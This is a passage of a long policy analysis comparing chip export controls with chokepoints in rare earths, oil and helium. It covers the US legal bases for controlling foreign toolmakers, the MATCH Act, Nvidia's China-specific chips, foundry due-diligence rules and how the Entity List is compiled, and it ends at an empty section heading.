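In 2010 Chinese customs offices acted inconsistently, and the government could deny that it was restricting rare earth exports. Under a licensing system, officials learn who the buyer is and what the material is for, so they can approve a carmaker's order while refusing an arms manufacturer's. The United States and the Netherlands control chipmaking equipment in much the same way. But the Chinese system is harder to enforce after export, because a foreign buyer can resell rare earths much more easily than an EUV machine.

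Camba expects US chip controls to outlast China's mineral controls. High prices and the fear of another cut-off attract governments and investors to mining and refining. The methods for separating rare earths originated in the West decades ago, and Australia, Brazil and the United States all have deposits. If new plants in Canada, Australia, Norway and Japan open as planned by the early 2030s, China will have much less power over buyers. Some buyers can rely on stockpiles for a while, such as the carmakers Hyundai and Kia, which hold about a year's stock of rare earths and magnets for their electric and hybrid cars.

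This argument is most convincing for light rare earths, such as cerium. Camba accepts that heavy ones like dysprosium and terbium will take longer, because they are harder to separate, their markets are small and China does almost all the processing. Dysprosium and terbium are among the metals that have needed a licence since April 2025.

Camba also argues that an export ban would hurt China's own magnet makers, citing a rise of about 40 per cent in a Chinese benchmark price for magnet materials in August 2025, after a disruption to shipments. A ban should normally lower domestic prices, since it leaves more material at home. Camba attributes the rise to hoarding and speculation, which is possible, but one price jump does not show that hoarding would outweigh the extra supply for long.

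Camba also applies the point about adaptation unevenly. If cutting off minerals drives other countries to build refineries, cutting off chip machines should drive China to build its own. Chinese toolmakers have already gained ground in polishing and other steps. The argument that chip controls last longer therefore depends on chip machines being harder to copy than refineries.

Even a temporary chokepoint can be useful in a negotiation. Camba credits China's threat with getting the United States to suspend the Affiliates Rule, which extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by parties on US lists. American negotiators in 2025 could not yet turn to the new refineries due in the early 2030s.

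### Oil after the closure of the Strait of Hormuz

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz soon nearly stopped. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which coordinates its member countries' emergency oil stocks, calls this the largest supply disruption in the history of energy markets. According to the IEA's *How global oil supplies have readjusted to help fill the huge gap* (2026), flows through the strait fell from about 20 million barrels a day to an average of 2.7 million from March to May. In early April a leading international oil price reached $144 a barrel, more than twice its pre-war level.

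Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the other Gulf producers wanted to keep selling oil. Iran has no authority over their oil companies, but it could make the Strait of Hormuz too dangerous for most ships. In August Iran's Revolutionary Guards, a branch of its armed forces, announced an agreement with Oman on each country's share of the strait and its revenues. They added that the strait would stay shut unless the United States accepted Iran's and Oman's conditions, according to *Iran and Oman reach accord on Strait of Hormuz, Revolutionary Guards say* (Ehab and Choukeir, 2026).

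Oil companies and governments found ways around the Strait of Hormuz surprisingly fast. Saudi Arabia pumped more oil through a pipeline to a Red Sea port, raising exports there from 2 million to more than 5 million barrels a day. The United Arab Emirates could send 1.8 million barrels a day through a pipeline to a port outside the strait, and it also sent tankers along the Omani coast with their tracking devices off. US exports of crude oil and fuels reached a record in May, almost a quarter higher than a year earlier.

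Oil stocks helped too. Companies and governments had 8.2 billion barrels in storage when the war began, and within two weeks the IEA's members agreed to release 400 million barrels from their emergency stocks. This was the largest such release ever, but alone it would have replaced the lost flow for only about 23 days. China, which had filled its storage in the months before, cut its crude imports by 4.6 million barrels a day between February and May.

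Some of the gap remained. The IEA estimated that world demand in the second quarter would be almost 5 million barrels a day lower than a year earlier, so part of the adjustment was people and companies using less oil because it was expensive or hard to get.

Oil prices had returned to their pre-war level by 25 June, after a preliminary deal between the United States and Iran, The Straits Times reported in *Oil back to pre-war levels, as US reassures Gulf allies* (2026). Fighting resumed in early July, according to Oil & Gas Journal, and oil stocks fell again. In its *Oil Market Report* (2026) for August, the IEA warned that the reserves that had cushioned the shock were running down rapidly. Withdrawals from storage since February had reached 410 million barrels.

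Exports recovered in the autumn even though the attacks continued. In October world supply exceeded demand for the first time since the war began, according to Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026). Reuters' *Gulf Oil Exports Edge Down in November* (2026) put Gulf exports at more than 83 per cent of the pre-war average in November, when at least 18 crude oil tankers were attacked. Prices still reflect the risk. Brent crude, an international benchmark, stood at $96.30 a barrel on 2 December after several tankers had struck mines, according to Ship & Bunker's *Oil Gains As Iran Sabre-Rattling Intensifies But Hormuz Flows Remain Intact* (2026).

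By November, crude exports had returned to 88 per cent of their pre-war level, but refined fuel exports were still about a third below theirs. Importers can replace crude with oil from any country that has wells and a port, but to replace diesel and jet fuel they also need a refinery with spare capacity.

Within about eight months, producers and buyers had largely worked around the loss of a route that once carried a fifth of the world's oil. By contrast, the Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, and Chinese fabs still have no other supplier.

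### Helium for chip factories

The war also interrupted the supply of helium, which fabs use to cool chips during production. Qatar produces about 30 per cent of the world's helium, as a by-product of natural gas. Iranian strikes on a gas facility reduced its output, and it also lost the sea route for its exports, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* (2026).

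Fabs have no good substitute for helium. A physicist told Marketplace, a US business news programme, that neon would work but might cost 10,000 times as much. Helium is also difficult to store because it is shipped as an extremely cold liquid that slowly boils away. The United States sold its national helium reserve in 2024 (Marketplace, *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?*, 2026).

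Taiwan looked especially vulnerable because it bought nearly 88 per cent of its helium imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 per cent four years earlier (Hsiao, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, 2026). In July China temporarily stopped exporting helium (ABC News, *China blocks exports of helium, key for chipmaking*, 2026), which tightened the market further.

Even so, no shutdowns were known by early November. A chemist told Marketplace that she had not heard of any company closing a plant. That is weak evidence, but a long stoppage at a major fab would be hard to hide. Polar Semiconductor, a chipmaker in Minnesota, said that one of its three suppliers was rationing deliveries. SK Hynix had said early in the war that it had enough stock and enough different suppliers to make any effect very unlikely, though it also had good reason to reassure customers.

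Asian buyers have turned to the United States for helium, according to *Helium shock threatens advanced chipmaking as Asia shifts dependence to the US* (Yu, 2026). Helium from Wyoming works as well as helium from Qatar once it is pure enough. Chipmakers can probably outbid many other users, since helium makes up little of a chip's cost. The loss of 30 per cent of world supply therefore caused a scramble for helium but did not stop chip production, as the loss of all of it would have.

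### Ore in the ground and capacity at the refinery

Akimitsu's figures for minerals contradict the idea that power over oil and minerals comes from geography while power over chips comes from skill. The figures compare how concentrated each mineral is among countries at three stages, using the same index that was applied to companies in the AI supply chain. Reserves are the part of a mineral in the ground that companies could extract profitably at current prices and with current technology.

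| Mineral | HHI of reserves | HHI of production | HHI of refining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 745 | 1,206 | 2,584 |
| Graphite | 1,833 | 6,114 | 8,649 |
| Cobalt | 2,815 | 5,562 | 6,241 |
| Tungsten | 3,064 | 6,242 | no figure |
| Rare earths | 3,394 | 5,054 | 8,100 |
| Gallium | no reserves of its own | 9,804 | no separate figure |

Mineral supply becomes more concentrated at each stage for which there are figures. China has only 1.3 per cent of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79 per cent of the world's cobalt. It has about a third of graphite reserves and processes 93 per cent of graphite. Reserves of some minerals are fairly concentrated too. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has half the world's cobalt reserves and mines 73 per cent of world output, and China has just over half the reserves of both tungsten and rare earths.

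Gallium is the clearest example. It occurs in trace amounts in bauxite, the ore of aluminium, and producers recover it while refining the ore into alumina. Western plants produce about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing bauxite and zinc processing could supply five times as much gallium as the world now produces, if the plants had the equipment to recover it.

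Reserve figures depend on prices and on where companies have looked, as well as on geology. A rise in price can turn worthless rock into a reserve. This supports Akimitsu's conclusion that investment matters more than nature, but it also means the numbers in the first column could change a good deal.

Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan once produced gallium but stopped when cheaper Chinese metal came on the market. Any new producer risks Chinese companies cutting their prices until it fails. A government can address this risk by paying for the plant or taking a share in the company. The US government has done so with several mineral companies, including Vulcan Elements and USA Rare Earth, according to Camba.

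Even with funding, a new mine takes ten years or more from discovery to first production, and construction alone takes four or five years at a known deposit. Drilling a shale oil well and starting production takes a few weeks to a few months. Installing recovery equipment at an existing alumina plant should be quicker than opening a mine, because the raw material already passes through the plant.

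Refineries resemble chip factories more than oil fields because companies built them, and they are in the country whose companies kept investing. Refining can also require know-how that is hard to copy, as China's restrictions on exporting its rare-earth processing technology suggest. But several countries have made gallium and separated rare earths before, whereas only ASML has ever made EUV machines for mass production.

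### Taiwan and the geography of chips

Chip production is also geographically vulnerable because most of the world's advanced foundry capacity is in Taiwan, which is prone to earthquakes and within reach of China's armed forces. China could cut off that capacity with a blockade, as Iran cut off Gulf oil, without any legal authority over TSMC. Chips are light enough to leave by air if planes can still fly, but the fuel, gases and chemicals the fabs need mostly have to arrive by sea.

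If the sea route to Taiwan closed, chip buyers would have a harder time than oil importers did in 2026. There is no large emergency stock of AI accelerators, and one would soon be out of date. Nvidia also can't simply send its designs to Samsung, because engineers have to adapt a chip to each foundry's process. New fabs outside Taiwan reduce the danger only slowly. A closure would deprive the whole world of chips, including China, whereas the Dutch government can refuse a licence to stop an ASML machine from reaching one particular fab.

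### Differences of kind and of degree

Several differences between chips and commodities are matters of degree. Replacing lost oil took weeks or months, developing new mineral supplies takes years, and developing a second source of EUV machines would probably take more than a decade. Concentration does not distinguish chips from commodities either, since China's share of gallium is almost as high as ASML's share of EUV machines.

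Buyers of chipmaking equipment, unlike buyers of oil or minerals, depend on the seller to keep using what they have bought. Once a tonne of gallium is in a buyer's warehouse, the seller no longer controls it. The buyer will eventually need more, which gives the seller some power over the buyer's future production, but any other producer can supply the next tonne. An installed EUV machine still needs ASML's support, so the Dutch government can weaken a fab that already has one by restricting that support.

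Oil chokepoints also differ in kind from those in minerals and chips, because a government can close an oil route by force but controls minerals and chips by ordering companies not to sell. Iran did not need any oil company to cooperate. China's licences for rare earths and Dutch licences for lithography machines both work through companies, which lets the two governments choose among buyers but also makes them depend on how well the companies carry out their orders.

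## How a government's orders reach a firm, and how firms respond

Most US orders about chips come from BIS, the Commerce Department's export control agency, which faces fewer constraints than most American regulators. Steinfeld, in *Chips, China and Choke Points*, explains that BIS can put a company on the Entity List without inviting public comment, and that it hears appeals against its own licence refusals. Its agents can issue subpoenas, work undercover and make arrests. Courts rarely overrule the government on national security. BIS can also notify a single company by letter that a particular product now needs a licence. The letter takes effect at once, and the public may learn of it only if the company tells its shareholders.

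BIS can use these powers only where US law gives it authority over the goods or the people involved. That authority is clear when an American company ships an American machine from California. But many of the chip industry's chokepoints are abroad, so the US government has had to find other legal grounds for giving orders there.

### The legal hooks

The most basic hook is a company's home, which gives BIS authority over Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA but not over ASML.

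US export law also covers American-made goods wherever they go. If a South Korean fab buys an American etching machine and later wants to sell it to a Chinese fab, it may need a licence from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), even though neither company is American.

A machine that a company builds abroad can also fall under US law because of the American parts in it. For most exports to China, the threshold is 25 per cent of the machine's value:

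US share = value of controlled US parts ÷ value of the finished machine × 100

Only parts that would themselves need a licence for China count. If a $60 million machine contains $9 million of such parts, the share is 15 per cent and the content rule does not apply. However, BIS can lower the threshold. Steinfeld describes how it did so in December 2024, when it extended US authority to a wide range of chipmaking equipment with any American content. China's suspended rare-earth rule works similarly, with a threshold of 0.1 per cent.

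The foreign direct product rule goes further, because it can apply to a product with no American parts. It covers goods made abroad with certain US technology, software or equipment if they are going to a specified place or buyer. BIS used it against Huawei in 2020. TSMC makes its chips in Taiwan but uses American machines, so it could no longer supply Huawei without a US licence. BIS has written separate versions of the rule for different products and buyers. By May 2025 there were eight, most of them less than seven years old.

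The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party argues in *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025) that such a rule could cover almost any modern machine, because almost all of them contain chips. Chipmakers everywhere use American software and tools, so the chips inside a Dutch or Japanese machine are products of US technology. In the committee's view, BIS could therefore claim authority over every chipmaking machine in the world without a new law.

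The last hook is US citizenship or residence. Since October 2022, anyone with either has needed a licence to support the production of advanced chips at fabs in China, no matter who employs them. According to Steinfeld, American equipment suppliers stopped installing machines in Chinese fabs and brought their staff home within days of the announcement. This hook lets BIS restrict the servicing of machines that American companies sold legally years earlier.

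### One ASML machine on its way to China

An immersion lithography machine shows how the legal grounds for controlling a firm work together. It is a DUV machine with a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which allows finer patterns. ASML assembles it in the Netherlands, and a Chinese fab has ordered one.

ASML needs permission from the Dutch government to export its more advanced immersion machines. Authority over two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, has moved from the US government to the Dutch government. In October 2023 BIS lowered the US-content threshold to zero for machines of this type bound for advanced Chinese fabs, so ASML had to apply to the US government for licences. The US rule did not apply where the exporting country controlled the machines itself, and in September 2024 the Dutch government introduced its own licence requirement. ASML announced that it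 would apply to the Dutch government from then on.

The foreign direct product rule could bring the machine back under US authority because it contains chips. But BIS exempted 33 countries from the version of the rule for chipmaking equipment, including the Netherlands and Japan. Both had introduced similar controls on the most advanced tools after talks with the United States. The House Select Committee on the CCP complains that these do not fully match US controls, because neither country restricts all tools and services for the Chinese companies on US lists.

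| Hook | What it gives Washington in this case |
|---|---|
| ASML's home | Nothing, because ASML is Dutch |
| Place of manufacture | Authority over parts that ASML ships from the United States, but not over the whole machine |
| US content | Authority only if controlled US parts exceed 25 per cent, since the stricter rule exempts the Netherlands |
| Foreign direct product rule | Nothing while the exemption lasts |
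| US staff | Authority over Americans who install or service the machine in an advanced Chinese fab |

The US government therefore needs the Dutch government to stop the finished machine from leaving the Netherlands and Dutch engineers from servicing it in China. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could formally remove the exemption at any time. If it did, ASML could comply with both governments by not selling, because a Dutch licence allows a sale but doesn't require it.

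Enforcing such a rule without the Dutch government's cooperation would be harder, because the goods would pass through Dutch customs and much of the evidence would be in ASML's Dutch offices. The United States could still punish the company. ChinaTalk lists fines, the seizure of assets and the loss of access to American technology as possible penalties. A fine is a more believable threat than cutting off technology, which would be almost impossible to carry out because Intel, Micron and TSMC's American fabs all depend on ASML.

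### The MATCH Act and its deadline for allies

Members of Congress from both parties want to end this reliance on Dutch and Japanese consent. In April 2026 four senators introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). It would give countries that make important chipmaking equipment 150 days to adopt controls as strict as the American ones. The Commerce Department would have to impose US controls on companies from any country that failed to do so.

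| Time after the bill becomes law | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Immediately | US officials start talks with the allied governments |
| 60 days | They give Congress a list of the equipment and Chinese fabs that the controls cover |
| 90 days | They brief Congress on the talks and on possible incentives for allies |
| 150 days | They certify for each ally that it has adopted the controls or that diplomacy has failed, in which case US controls follow |
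| Up to 240 days | The deadline if officials grant a single extension because the ally is taking verifiable steps |

The April text of the bill also uses almost every legal basis for US jurisdiction. It covers American goods, foreign goods made with US technology, foreign goods with any US content, and foreign goods containing chips. For chips, the bill presumes that the makers used US technology, which reverses the burden of proof. If an ally later adopted matching controls, the Commerce Department could lift its own, but it would have to restore them if the ally weakened its rules.

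The bill would ban sales of certain machines to anyone in China and restrict sales of nearly all equipment to particular fabs. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* names five companies whose fabs would all fall under the second restriction: Huawei, SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The House version originally banned sales of immersion lithography machines and cryogenic etching tools, which carve wafers at very low temperatures. House members later dropped the blanket ban on the etching tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*.

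Both restrictions cover servicing, and officials would normally have to refuse a licence for it. This would close the gap that lets a Dutch engineer do work in China that an American colleague is not allowed to do.

The country-wide ban exempts existing fabs in China if a foreign company owns and runs them and the ultimate parent is also foreign. Samsung and SK Hynix make large numbers of memory chips in such fabs. Without the exemption, the bill would damage these South Korean companies, which the United States relies on for high-bandwidth memory. The exemption does not cover fabs that foreign companies build later, and a fab would lose it if a Chinese buyer took over.

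The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November, citing Dutch sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML (IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that it went "way too far" and would put Europe at an unacceptable disadvantage. He said the damage would spread to other European countries' chip industries (Stan's *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*, 2026). If the bill became law, he would ask the US administration not to enforce it. On a visit to Beijing, foreign minister Tom Berendsen also objected to US law reaching into other countries (The News International's *Dutch minister comes forward about plans for US MATCH bill*, 2026).

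Sjoerdsma also said that Dutch companies decide for themselves which countries they export to (Darroch, 2026, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*). That is hard to reconcile with the Dutch ban on selling EUV machines to China. The objection to losing control over Dutch policy is more convincing. A government that has to copy another country's rules within 150 days has little say in them, and the bill gives it no vote on which machines or fabs US officials add later.

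The Dutch government has tried cooperation as well as protest. In June 2026 it joined Pax Silica, a US-led group that coordinates chip and AI supply chains, hoping to show Congress that further restrictions on ASML were unnecessary. It has also given way. In 2023 it criticised US restrictions but introduced its own controls on advanced ASML machines, which it later tightened several times.

By July, congressional leaders were planning to put the MATCH Act and two other bills on chip exports into the annual defence bill. The Chinese embassy in Washington condemned the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Congress passes a defence bill every year, so a measure inside it is much more likely to pass than one that needs its own vote.

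On 8 December 2026 the House and the Senate released separate drafts of the defence bill for fiscal 2027, with identical text on chip exports. Stan (2026), in *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act*, reports that both drafts keep the 150-day deadline, the licences for servicing and the exemption for foreign-owned fabs. The controls would expire after five years. McGuire, a former White House official, considers this version softer than the original but says it would still ban the use of US technology in exports of several important tools that China can buy today, according to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*.

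The MATCH Act was not yet law on 9 December, though a vote was possible that week. Sjoerdsma was in Washington that day to lobby against it, and he put its chance of passing at 90 per cent (The Hague Insider's *Dutch Foreign Trade Minister Sjoerdsma sees 90% chance of US MATCH Act* (2026)).

### What the toolmakers sell to China

Toolmakers have a strong reason to keep selling whatever the rules still allow. The House Select Committee asked the five largest (ASML, Applied Materials, KLA, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron) for figures on their customers, and all five cooperated. The committee's staff compared these figures, which covered the financial years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025, with Chinese company records and public information. The staff took the toolmakers' figures as accurate.

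The five companies earned $38 billion from China in 2024, or 39 per cent of their total revenue. The committee's growth rates imply that they earned about $23 billion there in 2022, or 25 per cent. Their dependence on China grew quickly while the United States, Japan and the Netherlands were tightening controls. Some of the growth probably came from stockpiling by fabs that expected a ban. In 2024 ASML sold more than half of its immersion lithography machines to China.

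The committee also asked for a list of each toolmaker's 30 biggest customers in China. Eight companies appeared on all five toolmakers' lists. The US government had placed five of them, including SMIC and YMTC, on one of three lists that restrict exports or investment or identify links to the Chinese military. The committee regards the other three, SwaySure, PST and SiEn, as part of a hidden network of fabs working for Huawei.

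The toolmakers made most of these sales before the United States put SwaySure, PST and SiEn on a list in December 2024. The committee also found that listed companies provided 45 per cent of four toolmakers' China revenue from 2022 to 2024, but this figure counts every company on a list when the committee wrote its report, including those not yet listed at the time of the sale. Selling to a listed company is not always illegal, and the committee did not accuse any toolmaker of breaking American, Dutch or Japanese law.

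The committee found that Lam may have moved some business from listed companies to newer ones that replaced them and were not listed until later. If so, Lam could follow every rule while still supplying fabs that served much the same purpose. The committee also found that ASML and Tokyo Electron earned more from listed companies as the United States restricted their American competitors. An American company that loses such a sale has good reason to want the same rules for its foreign rivals, so it can support the MATCH Act and still oppose tighter limits on itself.

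The toolmakers have responded differently. Mark Dougherty, who runs Tokyo Electron's US business, told Reuters in October 2025 that the industry's sales in China had begun to fall, partly because of new rules. He welcomed closer coordination between the American and Japanese governments. ASML has been more critical, telling Dutch members of parliament in December 2026 that the MATCH Act could backfire and provoke Chinese retaliation.

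The committee anticipates the industry's objection by arguing that the toolmakers can do without China, and it quotes their executives. Peter Wennink, then head of ASML, said that if China could not build new fabs, others would build them elsewhere, so ASML's outlook for 2030 would hardly change. KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, made a similar point. Both had shareholders to reassure, so their remarks may understate the loss. Still, it is awkward for the industry to warn governments that a ban would do serious harm while telling investors that it would matter little.

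Short-term sales can also hurt a toolmaker in the long run. An agency of the city of Shenzhen owns SwaySure and PST. It also owns SiCarrier, which is trying to make every main type of chipmaking machine. Western and Japanese toolmakers are therefore selling to sister companies of a firm that hopes to replace them, and SiCarrier's engineers may learn from their machines. But a toolmaker that refused to sell while its competitors continued would lose revenue to them.

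### Chips designed to fit the limits

Nvidia responded to export controls by changing its products. In October 2022 BIS restricted chips that reached two limits at once, one for computing performance and one for the speed at which a chip exchanges data with others, set at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 reached the speed limit exactly, so the company made a version for China, the A800, that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. It did the same with its newer H100, creating the H800. Both kept most of the computing power of the originals.

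A year later, BIS removed the limit on data exchange and relied on computing performance. It measures this by multiplying the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each number the chip works with. BIS also limited performance per square millimetre of silicon, which made it harder to divide one powerful chip into several permitted ones.

Nvidia then designed the H20. It performs 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

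148 × 16 = 2,368

The H20's score was just under 2,400, one of the new thresholds. An H100 scores more than six times as much. But BIS had set no limit on memory speed, and the H20 can read its memory faster than an H100 can. That makes it useful for running AI models that have already been trained, a task in which processors often wait for data.

| Chinese version | What Nvidia reduced | What BIS did next |
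|---|---|---|
| A800 and H800 | Speed of data exchange between chips | Dropped that limit in October 2023 and controlled computing performance |
| H20 | Computing performance | Required a licence for it in April 2025 |

The A800 and H800 were legal, and a government that publishes a numerical limit should expect companies to design products that stay within it. BIS could avoid this by leaving the limit vague, but then companies would not know what they could sell. With a clear limit, however, the controls take longer to work. Both chips remained on sale for about a year, long enough for Chinese AI companies to buy large numbers of them.

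Nvidia also lobbied to change the limits. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that export bans would push Chinese developers towards Huawei's chips and away from American technology. He met President Trump in July 2025, and a few days later Nvidia announced that the government would grant licences for the H20. The timing suggests that Huang influenced the decision but does not prove it, since the United States was also bargaining with China over rare-earth magnets at the time. Trump later allowed sales of the H200, a much stronger chip that Nvidia had not weakened for China.

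Congress may now limit what Nvidia can gain by persuading a president. Another bill in the defence package, the AI Overwatch Act, would require the Commerce Department to refuse licences for the most powerful AI chips. McGuire says it would keep Nvidia's Blackwell chips out of China for the next 18 months. The chip bills gained support after revelations about Huang's relationship with a former executive of the data-centre company Megaspeed. US officials accuse the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the accusation, and Huang told Congress that he had not shared sensitive information.

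### How foundries became gatekeepers

A limit on chips works only if someone checks who is really buying them. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020. Four years later the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI accelerator, the Ascend 910B, and found a die that TSMC had made. (A die is the piece of silicon that a manufacturer cuts from a wafer and packages as a chip.)

The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to the cryptocurrency hardware company Bitmain. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and told the American and Taiwanese governments what had happened. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. In November 2024 BIS ordered TSMC to stop shipping certain advanced chips to Chinese customers, and in January 2025 it put Sophgo on the Entity List.

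The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that Huawei obtained more than two million dies through a single false customer. Each Ascend 910B needs one die, so that customer may have supplied more chips than smugglers did in a whole year. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

TSMC had the chip's design but relied on Sophgo for information about who would use the chip. A foundry cannot easily find out how a customer uses the chips it orders, but it can see how large and complex they are, and a large die with many processing units is unlikely to be for a household appliance.

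The foundry due diligence rule of January 2025 uses this knowledge. It applies to logic chips, which process data, from the "16-nanometre" generation onwards. BIS presumes that any such chip is a restricted AI chip for data centres, so a foundry needs a licence to send it to China unless the foundry can overcome the presumption. Before the rule, TSMC could supply Sophgo as long as it had no reason to think that the chip was restricted.

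The rule gave foundries several ways to overcome the presumption. BIS approves some designers by name and treats others from friendly countries as authorised, so their own statement about a chip is enough. For other designers, a foundry that packages the chip itself outside China, or an approved packaging company, can confirm that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Nvidia's A100 has 54 billion, while the processor in a typical phone has well under 30 billion. The count is a good test because the companies that make and package a chip can check it themselves.

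BIS narrowed these options on 19 November 2026 in a rule that also controls chips for data centres serving Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the change affects chips from designers that BIS has neither approved nor authorised. A foundry or packaging company's options now depend on where the designer is located and where its ultimate parent is headquartered. A transistor count alone may therefore no longer be enough for a designer with a Chinese parent.

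The foundry rule gives BIS both of the powers that Farrell and Newman attribute to hubs, since it also requires foundries to report some of their customers to the agency. TSMC has little reason to resist. It has more orders for advanced chips than it can fill, so it can easily replace a doubtful Chinese customer, whereas another case like Sophgo's could lead to a large fine. A foundry with unused capacity would find such a customer harder to replace. BIS has no such leverage over SMIC, which has been on the Entity List since 2020 and makes chips for Huawei in China.

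### How much choice a foreign firm has

*A Chip War Made in Germany?* (Germann, Rolf and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways Washington can put pressure on foreign companies. It can ask an allied government to copy US controls, or it can apply its own law directly to companies that use American technology. The direct route is possible when there is what the paper calls "techno-dependency", meaning that a company has important factories and investments in the United States or needs American products and know-how.

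Germann and colleagues tested whether the most techno-dependent firms obey soonest by studying three German suppliers: Merck, which makes chemicals and gases for fabs; Siemens, which sells chip design software; and SÜSS MicroTec, a small toolmaker. They used company reports and commercial databases to trace each firm's American sites, suppliers and customers. All three depended heavily on the United States, yet they delayed, either waiting for a direct order from US officials or moving operations to reduce their legal risk.

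Sales to China do not fully explain this, because they were a modest part of revenue in at least two of the three cases. Germann and colleagues think the explanation lies with other German industries. Chip suppliers are closely tied to German carmakers, which have invested heavily in China and would suffer if it retaliated. These links are real, but they do not show what managers were thinking. A company may also delay because it loses nothing by waiting until someone orders it to act.

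ASML and Tokyo Electron, by contrast, followed the controls that their governments agreed with Washington. Some South Korean and Taiwanese companies began to reduce their business in China before anyone ordered them to, although South Korea and Taiwan send a larger share of their equipment exports there than Germany does. Germann and colleagues therefore reject both the idea that companies are mere tools of a state and the idea that multinationals can evade any law they dislike.

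Accounts that stress companies' freedom are right about the period before an order and the areas it leaves open. Lam could look for new customers, Nvidia could redesign its chips, and Siemens could wait. These accounts are less convincing once a government has given a specific order to a company it can punish. In May 2025 BIS told the three main suppliers of chip design software, including Siemens, to stop selling to China without a licence. Siemens, whose software business is based largely in Oregon, cut off its Chinese customers within days and restored their access in July, after BIS withdrew the order.

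Such orders work best on companies with few alternatives to American technology and much to lose in the United States. Some smaller German firms have less to fear. Raith, which makes machines that draw chip patterns with a beam of electrons, was still selling to China in 2024, after Japan had put export controls on this technology. Its machines are useful for research, though they can't replace ASML's in mass production. The US government would probably have needed the German government's help to stop those sales.

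## Designation lists: how the Entity List works

An export control can apply to a product, a destination or a named buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricts named buyers mainly through the Entity List, which covered more than 3,400 parties in September 2025, according to Kharon, a firm that sells data on corporate ownership. The list began in 1997 with buyers suspected of helping to spread weapons of mass destruction. A BIS rule (2008) widened the grounds for listing and gave listed parties the right to ask for removal.

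### From proposal to publication

On 12 September 2025 BIS made 32 additions to the Entity List, including Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics, a Chinese chip company, and its affiliates in China, Singapore and Taiwan. BIS accused the Chinese chip companies in this group of supporting military modernisation and getting around export controls, according to International Trade Insights (2025).

A listing starts in the End-User Review Committee, which has members from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Any of these agencies can propose a name. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the chair, who comes from Commerce, circulates the proposal, and the committee must vote within 30 days unless all members agree to wait.

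The members have to decide whether there is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the party threatens US interests. This standard, from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities*, requires far less proof than a criminal conviction. The party need not have broken any law, because a significant risk that it will act against US security or foreign policy is enough. The rule's examples include supporting terrorism, supplying weapons and obstructing a US inspection of where exported goods ended up. A company can also be listed because its own government keeps refusing to allow an inspection. The bureau cannot use this rule to list Americans or American companies.

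Adding a party to the list takes a majority, which means three votes whether four or five agencies take part. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to a more senior committee, then to a board above that, and finally to the president. If the agencies don't reach a majority in time, the case moves up a level automatically. Once the decision is final, no agency can delay publication by objecting again.

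The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then drafts and publishes the entry. The Fudan listing in its *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) took effect on 12 September, four days before the document appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette. A public warning period would have given the company time to stock up.

Each entry gives the party's name and addresses, the items that need a licence and the policy for judging applications. Many entries cover every item under US export law, including ordinary goods that other Chinese companies can buy freely. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses a licence unless the applicant gives it a strong reason not to. Under "case-by-case" review, BIS considers each application without that presumption. The exceptions that let exporters make some shipments without a licence almost never apply to listed parties.

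An entry restricts what a company can buy, but not what it can sell. Senator Tom Cotton has therefore asked for two measures against CXMT, one to deny it American technology and one to keep its products out of the US market.

### Who holds the pen

The voting rules appear to let three agencies list a company even if Commerce disagrees, but the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, shows that this is harder in practice. US officials suspect Megaspeed of arranging for advanced Nvidia chips to reach China. Singapore's authorities ran their own inquiry into server purchases and found insufficient evidence of offences by the company's former chief executive.

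Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had for months favoured listing Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Dec. 10 on Nvidia Chip Export Case* (2026). The Trade Representative has no seat on the committee, but the other three would make a majority of its five members. Asked about the delay, Bessent said, "Commerce has the pen." Commerce circulates the proposals and drafts the published entries, so it can slow a listing at either stage. It is not publicly known at which stage the Megaspeed case stalled, or whether the committee voted.

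Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick agreed to answer questions about the case in the Senate on 10 December. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Mark Kelly had introduced a bill in June to speed up decisions on proposed changes to the list (Ripon Advance, *Blackburn proposes legislation to expedite changes to nation’s Entity List*, 2026).

### Getting off the list

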